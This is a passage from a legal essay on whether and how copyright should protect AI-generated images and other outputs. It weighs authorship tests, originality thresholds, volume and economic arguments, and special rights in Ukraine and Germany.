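On the first step, Bishop points out that the Act covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", so a picture is a pictorial work whether it is made with a paintbrush, a camera or generative software. The agency agrees that authors may use machines, and its 2025 report concluded that existing law could deal with AI without a new rule. It believes it already applies one test to everyone. The words Bishop relies on concern the medium that holds a work, not who created it. A law can be neutral about tools and still require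 that a person determined the expression.

Bishop also cites decisions from the 1980s that protected video game displays, even though a computer program generated them. But the games' developers had designed what the program displayed. A person who types a prompt hasn't designed the output in that way, so these cases don't settle whether that person is its author.

### How Atari won a second look at *Breakout*

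The second step has strong support, including a case in which judges told the Copyright Office it was asking for too much creativity. In Atari's video game *Breakout*, players use a paddle to hit a ball against a wall of colored rectangles. The Office refused to register the game's images and sounds. In 1989, an appeals court sent the case back because it could not tell what standard the Office had applied. The Office refused again, calling the wall, ball and paddle simple geometric shapes. Its lawyer later suggested that Atari could have drawn a wall that looked like brick, perhaps with ivy.

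In *Atari Games Corp. v. Oman* (1992), a year before she joined the Supreme Court, Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the second refusal to register the game unreasonable. The ball was square, the paddle shrank during play, and the angle of each bounce depended on where the ball hit the paddle, not on the laws of physics. None of these choices was obvious or inevitable. Ginsburg wrote that it was not the agency's task to set the threshold or "ratchet it up" beyond the minimal spark the law requires. She ordered the agency to reconsider the application, but not to register the game.

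Bishop quotes this passage against the agency's AI policy. The passage does prevent the agency from requiring more creativity in an AI user's picture than in a painter's. But nobody in that case doubted that Atari had designed *Breakout*, so Ginsburg only had to consider how creative the game was. The agency did not refuse Allen's picture for being too simple, which would have gone against her ruling.

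Bishop would also bring back the agency's old "rule of doubt", under which it registered a work if a court might reasonably find it copyrightable. Myers (2025), in *Dr. Thaler Is Right, In Part*, similarly thinks that infringement lawsuits are better than application forms for working out what a person contributed. The proposal has some appeal while Allen's case is undecided, since the agency is refusing applications on a point that no court has settled. But the presumption that registration normally brings would force anyone who had copied an AI picture to disprove a claim that the agency itself doubted. Noting the doubt on the certificate might reduce that problem.

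### How short can a prompt be?

Lee and Bishop disagree about the third step. Bishop thinks that even the prompt "image of a leather tome" contains a creative spark. Lee typed the single word "love" into Midjourney and concluded that doing so was not a creative selection or arrangement of anything in the resulting pictures. Lee's approach gives these results:

| What the person does | Copyright in the output? |
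|---|---|
| Types a prompt of one or two words | No |
| Prompts for a picture, song, film or chart, with a slightly creative selection or arrangement of its elements | Yes, but thin |
| Asks for an essay or a novel and writes none of it | No |
| Lets a system generate something without any human selection or arrangement | No |

Bishop looks for the spark in the prompt, while Lee looks for a person's selection or arrangement in the output. Lee's version is better because the copyright would cover the output. If the prompt "image of a leather tome" were enough, its writer could stop people from copying a picture whose colors, lighting and background the writer never mentioned. The prompt probably wouldn't qualify even as text, since copyright doesn't protect short phrases.

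The third row of the table is awkward for a theory of one threshold. Lee's explanation is that whoever composes an essay's sentences is its author, and that copyright in selection alone would blur the line between ideas and expression. The same worry applies to pictures. Suppose one user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who hides a shipwrecked thief, and another asks for a painting of the same scene. If the first has supplied only ideas, it is hard to see why the second has supplied expression. Lee replies that courts have long accepted selection and arrangement as authorship in visual works. But in cases like *Sarony*, the artist selected particular objects and put them in particular places, which the user who asked for the painting did not do.

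### From the prompt to the picture

Lee's best evidence for the fourth step is *Zarya of the Dawn*. The same character appears in 24 of Kashtanova's images, some close-up and some full-length, and the background is always deserted. Lee argues that nobody could get such consistent results from a random process. Some of the choices Lee lists, such as leaving New York empty, are easy to see in the pictures. The character's face is weaker evidence, because Kashtanova chose whose face to use but did not design it. Kashtanova kept the face consistent partly by putting the actor Zendaya's name in the prompts, which presumably worked because Midjourney had learned what Zendaya looks like.

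Lee also compares authors with inventors, whom the Constitution mentions in the same clause. An inventor can patent an accidental discovery, and Congress has provided that the way someone made an invention does not count against it. Lee sees no reason to make authors control their process when inventors don't have to. But an inventor who recognizes what an accident has produced then has the idea that the patent protects. Copyright does not protect ideas, so recognizing a good picture is not enough to make someone its author.

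A 1976 congressional report accepted that someone who records birdsong can be the author of the recording. That person doesn't decide what the birds sing, so an author evidently doesn't have to control the subject. But they can decide how to capture, process and edit the sound. Someone who prompts an AI system often does the reverse, choosing the subject while the system determines most of what it looks like.

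Lee also warns that the agency bases its rule on the Constitution. If courts agreed, Congress could not relax the rule by passing a law. That would be a serious problem, but the D.C. Circuit avoided it in Thaler's case by relying on the statute alone.

### Are courts too lenient with photographers?

Kaiser and colleagues defend the agency's close look at AI images and think that courts have become careless about photographs. Besides the picture of the arrest, they discuss three American cases:

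- A dentist took before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth in five minutes. The trial judge found no creativity in them, but an appeals court reversed, giving the dentist credit for taking close-ups and telling the patient to smile and look at the camera.
- A wedding guest at a golf club held up a phone and photographed Donald Trump, who had turned up unexpectedly. The defendants did not even dispute that the picture was original.
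- A woman recorded a man sexually harassing her by leaving her phone running in her purse. The court found her "quick creative judgments" about what it would capture barely enough for the case to continue.

Szynol (2025) describes a similar ruling about footage in the Netflix series *Tiger King*. The operator had left the camera running on a tripod, but the trial court still found some originality in the angle, lighting and framing.

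Kaiser and colleagues also imagine that Sarony finishes photographing Oscar Wilde and sits down in Wilde's chair. Wilde wanders over to the camera and presses the shutter without thinking. Kaiser and colleagues believe a modern court would almost certainly give Wilde the copyright, even though Sarony had arranged the room, the light and the camera. They compare Wilde to someone who writes a prompt, because both cause a picture to exist without really controlling what is in it.

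They propose that people who sue over a picture should have to identify their creative choices at the start of the case, much as patent owners have to identify what others have infringed. A choice would count only if it foreseeably led to something expressive in the picture. A photographer who crouches in the same spot for days to catch a jumping fish would qualify, but not someone who happened to press the button at the right moment or whose single prompt happened to produce a pleasing image.

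The first part seems useful and fairly easy to carry out. In one case, a photographer suing over his pictures could not confidently tell them from those another photographer took of the same subject that day. Making him explain his choices earlier might have exposed the problem.

The second part is harder to apply. The patient photographer can foresee a jumping fish but not its exact shape or the pattern of the splash. A user who asks an image generator for a jumping fish can foresee one too. To tell the two apart, a court would have to ask who determined how the fish looks, which brings back the control test.

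Their examples also mix the question of how creative a person's choices must be with the question of whether those choices determined the work. The dentist's choices were ordinary, but they determined what the photograph shows. Allen's may have been far more inventive, but it is unclear how many of them determined what his picture looks like. The dentist's case shows that courts accept very little creativity, not that they ignore where it came from. The phone in the purse is better evidence of unequal treatment, because the woman could not see what it was recording. Courts could be stricter about recordings like that without changing the result for ordinary snapshots, since most people at least look at what they are photographing.

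Kaiser and colleagues also consider extending the lenient treatment of photographs to AI images, which would be protected only against copying of the image itself. Another user who got a similar picture from the same prompt would not normally infringe, so people who write prompts would find it much harder to monopolize ideas. Kaiser and colleagues still prefer stricter review, because even weak copyrights can discourage other people's work and because courts that handle only easy cases will be badly prepared for hard ones. The large number of AI images would add to the first concern.

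### Creators with disabilities

Another argument for the low bar is fairness to people who cannot use a brush or camera but can describe what they want. If someone can make pictures only with words, a rule that gives prompts little weight seems to deny that person a right that other artists have.

The Copyright Office replied in its 2025 report that it supports creators with disabilities, and that copyright remains available when they use AI as a tool to adapt their own expression. Its example was the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. A production team used AI to recreate his voice for a new song, and the Office registered the recording because the team had used AI as a tool, not to generate the expression.

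The reply is convincing for people who can supply the expression themselves. The control test doesn't require anyone to use their hands, so a paralyzed novelist who dictates every sentence is the author of the novel, and someone who draws with eye movements is the author of the drawing.

The case for one threshold is less convincing when applied to someone who can make a picture only by describing it. A description determines only some of what appears in a picture, so that person will find it harder to qualify for copyright than an artist who can draw, even though the same rule applies to both. Granting copyright for every creative prompt would remove this disadvantage, but it would also cover the many users who could make pictures in other ways. A narrower solution is software that lets people place and change individual parts of a picture by voice, as long as the copyright office treats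 spoken edits like edits made with a mouse.

### Raising the bar for everyone

The high version of the threshold would borrow from patent law, which excludes inventions that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. *Hoisting Originality* (Miller, 2009) argues for a similar requirement in copyright, to encourage authors to break with the routine expression of their genre. *Originality's Other Path* (2021) traces the idea to Justice Samuel Nelson's 1850 decision about music, and notes that some courts have demanded patent-like creativity from people who arrange existing music.

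The law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, in a 2009 article called *Originality*, would instead adjust the strength of protection. Buccafusco, Burns and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Tests of Intellectual Property Laws’ Creativity Thresholds*, summarize their three rules:

1. The author of a highly original work would be safe from claims by the owners of earlier works.
2. What a successful owner could recover would depend on which of the two works was more original.
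3. If a barely original work closely resembled an earlier one, the court would presume copying.

The third rule would be hard on photographers because the second tourist at the bridge would have to prove they had never seen the first tourist's picture, which is often impossible.

Under Miller's approach, the first tourist and the dentist would probably have no copyright to enforce. Allen's prize-winning picture might meet the higher threshold, but he could still lose because the threshold would not settle who made the picture. Raising the threshold would therefore narrow the gap between snapshots and AI images mainly by taking protection away from snapshots.

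A higher bar would also make judges decide what is routine in each kind of art, which Holmes thought they should avoid. Buccafusco and colleagues mention critics who doubt that a higher bar would pick out the culturally valuable works. AI makes it harder to judge what is routine. If anyone can generate a competent seascape in a minute, a court might call every competent seascape routine, including one that took a painter a month.

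### Do people create better work when the bar is higher?

Miller's proposal and that of Parchomovsky and Stein both assume that people will be more creative if the law demands more of them. Some psychologists have found the opposite, that large rewards can make people choke or lose their own interest in a task. Buccafusco and colleagues tested the question with four experiments. They recruited people online and awarded a $500 prize by lottery. The participants had different chances of winning, depending on which group they were in:

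- In the "no incentive" group, everyone got one lottery ticket, whatever their score.
- In the "copyright" group, people got a ticket for every point they scored.
- In three "patent" groups, people also got a ticket for every point, but only if they finished in the top 50, 25 or 5 percent.

The researchers gave each experiment a different task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fill a wagon with the most valuable goods without exceeding a weight limit | The patent groups did better than the copyright group |
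| List unexpected kinds of "key", such as "monkey" | The top-25-percent group gave more creative answers than the copyright group |
| Name things that a simple black-and-white figure could be | No significant difference between the copyright and patent groups |
| Find two numbers that add up to a target | No significant difference between any of the groups |

The wagon task produced the clearest effect. In the group without an incentive, 45.1 percent of people overloaded the wagon, compared with 19.4 percent in the copyright group and 11.3 percent in the patent groups. Whether people had to reach the top half or the top 5 percent made no significant difference. The last task, adding numbers, tested whether the thresholds merely made people try harder at everything. They apparently did not, since the task required no creativity and the groups scored about the same.

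These results are good evidence against the idea that a high bar would make people perform worse under pressure, but weaker evidence that it would improve art. Filling a wagon is closer to engineering than to photography, and the picture task showed no effect. The participants had only a few minutes and knew exactly what the threshold was, while most people who take snapshots never think about copyright. The researchers wrote that their work was "not close to answering with finality" whether copyright should have a higher threshold.

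They also asked 186 people which rules they would prefer, and 86 percent chose the copyright rules. That is unsurprising, since under those rules nobody could lose every ticket by falling just short of a cutoff. A legislature would have to weigh any gain in creativity against the loss to people who fell short, whose work anyone could then copy.

The experiments provide even less evidence about prompts, because they did not examine how people use generative AI. A higher threshold might make users revise their prompts more carefully, or just generate more pictures and pick the strangest.

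### A dog, a cat and a scale

If copyright excluded everything routine, defendants would probably argue that a work was routine because AI could have made it. One defendant, a company that breeds Labradors, has already made a similar argument under current law. It had copied an entire photograph into a blog post about overweight dogs. Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, had made the photograph for a dog food campaign. It shows a dog with its front paws on a scale and a cat nearby, both looking at the dog's weight, with the dog's collar lying next to the scale. The post had been viewed 43 times when the company took the picture down, according to *Blogger’s Photo Republication Isn’t Fair Use* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

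The breeder claimed fair use, a defense that depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. According to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*, the breeder argued that the photograph had no real commercial value for copying to harm, because AI could have generated a similar picture.

Chief Judge Matthew Brann rejected the argument in May 2026. He noted that the breeder could also have photographed its own dogs or, with enough talent, repainted the *Mona Lisa*. By the breeder's logic, copyright would protect only works "which no machine or human could recreate". He accepted that this one blog post had done Vedros little harm, but he thought photographers would have much less reason to make such pictures if many customers copied them without paying.

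Brann was ruling on fair use, so he did not have to decide how creative a photograph must be to be protected. His reasoning still fits the originality test, which has never depended on whether someone else could have made the same work. Vedros made the photograph without copying it, and that doesn't change when a machine learns to make similar ones. Likewise, Allen cannot become the author of Midjourney's image by showing that a painter could have painted it.

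Goldman's blog also reports that its author gave ChatGPT a prompt paraphrasing the court's description of the photograph. The resulting image had upside-down numbers on the scale but was good enough to illustrate a blog post. The prompt specified the animals, the dog's paws, the direction of both animals' gaze and the position of the collar. Bishop would surely find a creative spark in those details, and Lee might find a creative selection. But Vedros made that selection, so the person who typed the prompt did not originate it and would need to have added something to meet even the low bar.

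The breeder could probably have avoided the lawsuit by generating a picture like that, because Vedros does not own the idea of a dog and a cat reading a scale. But under the Copyright Office's approach, the breeder could not have stopped another dog seller from copying the generated picture.

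## The case for a different rule for AI material

If the same low threshold applied to human works and AI outputs, the person who typed the prompt about the dog and the cat might get copyright in the picture after a few seconds' work, and could do it again a minute later. People who want a separate rule for AI material worry largely about that repetition.

A separate rule could be a stricter test or a weaker right, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the other. Under a stricter test, the lighthouse designer would have to show much more about her 30 prompts than a photographer has to show about a snapshot. With a weaker right, she might qualify fairly easily but get only five years of protection instead of her lifetime plus seventy years.

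### Friedmann's two standards

The law professor Danny Friedmann thinks the Copyright Office already applies a stricter test to AI users without admitting it. In his view, it expects them to picture the whole image beforehand and control everything about how it is made, which nobody expects of photographers. One of his examples is Thomas Mangelsen's photograph of a salmon leaping into a bear's mouth in Alaska. Mangelsen had tried for a week to get the shot, and did not know whether he had caught the moment until he saw the developed film weeks later.

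The accusation is somewhat exaggerated, because the agency accepts that a photographer can leave a camera running without knowing what will walk past. But Friedmann doesn't want equal treatment. He would treat AI users differently and say so openly, in order to favor human authors and slow the "dilution of human culture". His plan has four main parts:

1. Users disclose which parts of a work AI generated.
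2. AI companies keep a database of what their systems generate, and the Copyright Office compares applications with it.
3. Until that is possible, AI-generated material gets neither copyright nor any special right.
4. After that, AI-assisted works could get a weak right, lasting perhaps five years in total or covering only exact expression. Users would have to prove their own contribution.

In return, AI companies would get access to registered works for training, along with the information they need to pay the authors.

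The moratorium in the third step is stricter than any test. Once it ends, however, Friedmann would require no more creativity than *Feist* does. He would change what users have to prove and the protection they receive, so his second standard mostly amounts to a weaker right.

### Could the database work?

The database would work well for catching one kind of lie. If someone registered a Midjourney picture as their own drawing, an examiner could find the original there, which examiners can't do now.

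The database would be much worse at measuring what an honest user contributed. Comparing a finished picture with the generated one shows only what the user changed afterward. The lighthouse designer changed nothing after her last prompt, so the two pictures would match and she would seem to have contributed nothing. Yet Friedmann himself thinks that increasingly detailed instructions can become expression, and compares the user to a witness directing a police sketch artist. The database would need the designer's prompts and drafts to credit her for that, and an examiner would still have to decide how much they determined the picture. Friedmann concedes that his special right works only if someone can quantify the human contribution, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that for 30 prompts.

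The database would also have gaps, because anyone can run an open model such as Stable Diffusion on their own computer, where no company records the output. Detection software may not fill them. OpenAI announced in January 2023 that it could identify AI-written text, but it had given up that claim by July. The database would also produce false matches. If an artist uploaded her own drawing to have it sharpened, the database would then contain a near copy of it.

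Guan's *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law* proposes a more practical system that keeps the current threshold. Applicants would describe their contribution under four headings: the specific constraints they set, how they steered the system, what they selected and arranged, and what they edited. They would keep records to support each claim, and the certificate would state what was protected. The second heading would cause the most disputes, because steering counts only if it "predictably" shapes the expression, and Allen and the agency disagree about whether it does. But the proposal shows that the agency could ask for better evidence without adopting a second threshold.

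### 1,920 pictures a day

The argument from volume goes roughly like this:

1. Every copyright burdens other people, who have to avoid copying the work, get permission or risk a lawsuit.
2. A low threshold kept this burden bearable because people need time to make things.
3. AI removes most of that limit.
4. The same threshold would therefore create far more copyrights, many of them in works that took almost no effort or money.
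5. So AI material should face a stricter test or get a weaker right.

Allen's version of Midjourney returned four images in about a minute. Someone who entered a new prompt every minute for eight hours would have 1,920 images. Over 250 working days, that makes 480,000 images, nearly as many as the applications the Copyright Office examines in a year. If one slightly creative prompt were enough for copyright, this person would gain 480,000 copyrights a year, each lasting until seventy years after the person's death.

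Music provides good evidence for the third premise. The streaming service Deezer says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about 33 million a year, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. But these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, so few people seem to be listening to them.

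The second premise is weaker than it seems, because photography long ago removed much of the limit that time places on how many pictures a person can make. A phone in burst mode takes about ten pictures a second, or 1,920 in just over three minutes. Copyright survived because hardly anyone enforces rights in their spare snapshots. However, the pictures in a burst are nearly identical, whereas the AI user could have 1,920 different pictures, many of them good enough to sell.

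The bigger problem is that the premises don't establish the need for a separate rule. Under the control test, a person has to determine the expression, and that takes time. Suppose it takes 30 rounds of prompting at six minutes each, which is about the fastest that Allen worked. One picture then takes three hours, so the user finishes two or three a day instead of 1,920. The volume argument is therefore a strong objection to Bishop's view that a prompt like "image of a leather tome" is enough, but a much weaker reason to add anything to the human authorship test.

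Businesses can also limit volume themselves, without having to decide whether anything is original. Guan notes that Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures from contributors in 2022. After a flood of low-quality AI books, Amazon limited authors to three self-published books a day.

### Who would the extra copyrights get in the way of?

Copyright restricts only copying, so a painter who has never seen any of the 480,000 pictures can paint whatever they like. The All the Music project is an extreme case. In 2020 the lawyer Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin announced that they had used a program to write every possible 12-note melody from a set of eight pitches, 8<sup>12</sup> or about 68.7 billion in all. They dedicated the collection to the public domain, hoping to help songwriters who get sued over short tunes.

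If Riehl and Rubin had claimed copyright instead, they could have stopped almost nobody, because infringement requires copying and songwriters don't compose by searching through 68.7 billion melodies. Their copyright probably wouldn't have been valid either, because a program that writes down every possibility selects nothing, much as Rural selected nothing when it listed every subscriber. The copying requirement also limits what the project can do for songwriters. Someone who copied a hit can't escape liability by showing that the tune was also on Riehl and Rubin's hard drive.

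So AI users can't use up all the pictures or melodies. They could still make lawsuits more common, because courts usually infer copying from similarity and the defendant's opportunity to see or hear the earlier work. Even a defendant who honestly denies copying may lose. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each protected picture has a one-in-ten-million chance of looking suspiciously like a new poster by accident. With one user's 480,000 pictures online, the poster's designer has about a 5 percent chance of an accidental match. With a hundred such users, the designer should expect about five matches. Whatever the true figure is, the expected number of accidental matches rises in proportion to the number of protected pictures. Image-search software would make the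 matches easy to find. Friedmann worries about "copyright trolls" who generate endless variations and then sue later users.

The trolls would face some obstacles. They would have to register US works before suing, and a defendant could argue that a resemblance means little when there are 48 million pictures to resemble. AI users who kept their prompts might even find it easier than painters to prove they didn't copy. But if the claimant's picture was in the model's training data, the defendant may have copied it without knowing. If both sides used the same model, Lemley's problem of similar pictures without copying comes up again. Sorting this out could cost far more than the picture is worth.

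### If works are cheap to make

Cost provides a separate argument for a different rule. Burk (2023), in *Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do*, starts from the usual economic case for copyright, that works are expensive to create and cheap to copy. There was no real need for copyright when people copied books by hand, but printing and then computers made copying cheap. AI makes the first copy cheap too, so creators have less money to recover and need less incentive. For instance, a film producer could have an AI system generate a score instead of hiring a composer.

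Courts can't apply a labor standard, granting or refusing copyright based on the time or money spent on a work, but a legislature can consider both when it decides how much protection to offer. But a rule that gave weaker protection to works made with little time or money would not divide works neatly into human and AI. Snapshots would be among the first works to get weaker protection, while Allen's picture took 114 hours of prompting and the imaginary encyclopedia publisher spent $200,000 on its AI illustrations.

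Burk doesn't use the argument to defend a higher threshold. He expects people to pay more for things they know a person made, as Victorian customers did when William Morris sold handcrafted furniture in an age of factories. He therefore thinks trademarks and other ways of certifying where a work came from will matter more. If he is right, human authors could benefit from a reliable "made by a person" label without a change to the originality test.

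### Would more protection mean more good work?

Before its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office heard much the same arguments about incentives that Elmahjub and Thaler's supporters make. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, told the agency that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" was driven by hopes of copyright in outputs.

The Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance, which represent authors and other copyright owners, went further, arguing that protection would encourage people to generate so much material that human creators could no longer earn a living. The agency largely agreed and concluded that "the case has not been made" for additional protection, either through copyright or a special right. It was not convinced that anyone needed new incentives, and it feared that a large volume of AI material would make good work harder to find.

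One gap in this reasoning is that AI pictures compete with illustrators' work even without copyright. Refusing protection gives people less reason to generate pictures for sale, but it also lets anyone reuse existing ones for free, which may make them tougher competition. The agency did not show which effect is larger.

Limited evidence on prices suggests that buyers of AI art care about copyright, which counts against the claim that copyright provides no incentive. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, cite a finding that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent after a US court held that AI-generated art could not be copyrighted. But the fall in price does not show how many projects disappeared, or whether customers went back to human illustrators or paid less for AI art.

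In music, refusing copyright protects human creators more directly. American songwriters get some of their streaming royalties from a pool run by the Mechanical Licensing Collective. The Copyright Office has told the collective that songs without a human author don't qualify for the license that funds the pool. People have tried to collect the money anyway, and in September 2024 federal prosecutors announced charges against a North Carolina musician over streaming fraud involving AI. If fully AI-generated songs did qualify, each one streamed would take a share of the pool.

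### An economic model of the choice

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes economic theory on generative AI and intellectual property as still limited, and names Yang and Zhang's model as one of two early contributions. The model covers two periods and has three kinds of participant:

- A regulator decides how much protection AI content gets, as a fraction of what human content gets. It also decides how much AI companies must pay for the works they train on.
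- Creators with different levels of skill choose whether to make something themselves, use AI or make nothing. AI lowers their costs, but the quality of what they make depends on the model.
- One AI company buys human content to improve its model for the second period. It offers creators the best value it can without making a loss, which is how Yang and Zhang represent competition.

The most skilled creators work without AI, those in the middle use it, and the least skilled make nothing. When the AI model improves, some people from both of the other groups start using it.

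The effect of copyright protection for AI content depends on how much training material already exists. If there is plenty, stronger protection always helps creators. Consumers pay more, but may also get more content and better AI. If training material is scarce, stronger protection draws people away from making the human content that an AI company needs to improve its model. In that case, letting the company train without paying helps AI development and overall welfare only if protection for AI content is weak.

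The second result depends on the assumption that only human content improves the AI model. Yang and Zhang say their main insights hold as long as human content is more useful for training than AI content. If AI companies learned to train equally well on AI material, this drawback of protecting it would disappear. Their model also treats protection as a matter of degree, so it is more informative about a weaker right than about a stricter test. It does not identify a single best level of protection, which depends mostly on whether the regulator cares more about creators, consumers or AI development.

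### What 432 people thought

For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) asked 432 people about AI images as part of an online art competition. One group used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make a portrait, a landscape or an abstract picture, and then judged their own entry. A second group did the same and then judged four pictures by people in the first group. A third group only judged. The judges could see each creator's prompts, all the images the creator had generated and how long the creator had taken. The ten highest-rated entries appeared in an online gallery and won $25 each.

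Participants rated how much creativity, effort and skill had gone into each picture, and said who its authors were. They also chose who should have the right to display and copy it, and could name as many people or companies as they liked.

Participants generally thought that making AI art took creativity and effort, but not necessarily skill. They were most likely to name the users and the artists whose work had trained the model as authors and rights holders, and less likely to name the AI company or the model itself. People also rated their own pictures more generously than other people's, especially when money depended on it. Surprisingly, creators were less likely to call themselves authors than judges were to call them authors.

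These answers don't fit either version of a separate rule very well. Many participants wanted to share the rights with the training artists, which neither a stricter test nor a shorter term would do. The study also didn't include human-made pictures for comparison, so it can't show whether people want a different threshold for AI. Participants' belief that users put in effort is irrelevant to copyright under *Feist*. Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion matters partly because copyright can encourage people to create only if they understand it. That seems a better reason to explain the rules clearly than to change them.

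### Weaker rights in Ukraine and Germany

Ukraine has had a special right for AI material since January 2023. It covers what the law calls non-original objects generated by a computer program. The object must differ from similar existing ones and be produced without a person's direct involvement. The right lasts 25 years from the start of the year after the object was generated. It goes to whoever owns the rights in the program or has a license to use it, and does not include a right to be named as author.

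This would help the encyclopedia publisher, which could sue a rival for copying its 5,000 pictures. But someone would still have to decide what a person contributed, because Ukraine gives ordinary copyright to works that people create with a computer's help. The lighthouse designer could face much the same argument about her 30 prompts, and the outcome would determine whether her protection lasted 25 years or her lifetime plus 70 years.

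The Ukrainian right also does little to limit how many pictures one person can hold rights in. The user with 1,920 pictures a day might get a right in every one that was different enough, without showing any creativity. After 25 years they could hold rights in 12 million pictures. Friedmann's five-year term would limit the total to 2.4 million, even if every picture qualified. A special right like this is weaker than copyright, but it would still add to the burden on other people in the United States, where purely AI-generated material now has no protection.

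A country can also have a second right for slight human works, as Germany does. Its copyright act protects photographs that are too plain to count as original, under mostly the same rules as other photographs but for a shorter term, normally fifty years from publication. If someone publishes a snapshot at thirty and dies at eighty, this right expires in the year of their death, while an ordinary copyright would last another seventy years.

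Because of this right, German courts often don't have to decide whether a snapshot is original. In 2018 the country's highest civil court applied the right to a museum's photographs of its paintings, which were similar to the faithful copies denied copyright in *Bridgeman*. Germany has since excluded reproductions of public-domain art, as EU law requires. The right probably doesn't cover AI images, because they aren't made with a camera. It is a good precedent for giving slight works a shorter term, but not for treating AI works worse than human ones, since it applies to photographs that people take.

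| Right | What it covers | Usual term | What the user with 1,920 pictures a day would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Slightly creative human expression | Life plus 70 years | Nothing for prompts alone, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Friedmann's proposed right | AI-assisted works with a proven human contribution | Perhaps 5 years | Rights only in pictures with enough proof |
| Ukraine's special right | Material generated without direct human involvement | 25 years | Possibly a right in every picture |
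| Germany's right in simple photographs | Photographs too plain for copyright | 50 years | Probably nothing |

The US Copyright Office has doubts about special rights in general. Congress created one for semiconductor chip designs in 1984 and later another for boat hulls, but the office thinks there is too little experience with them to predict how one for AI would work. A technology trade group told the office that such rights tend to become obsolete quickly as technology changes.

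Friedmann points out that a special right would have a practical advantage because countries could require registration for it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, doesn't let them require foreign authors to register before getting copyright. Even a small registration fee would discourage people from claiming everything they generate. At $5 a picture, the user would have to pay $2.4 million a year to protect all 480,000, while the encyclopedia publisher could protect its 5,000 illustrations for $25,000.
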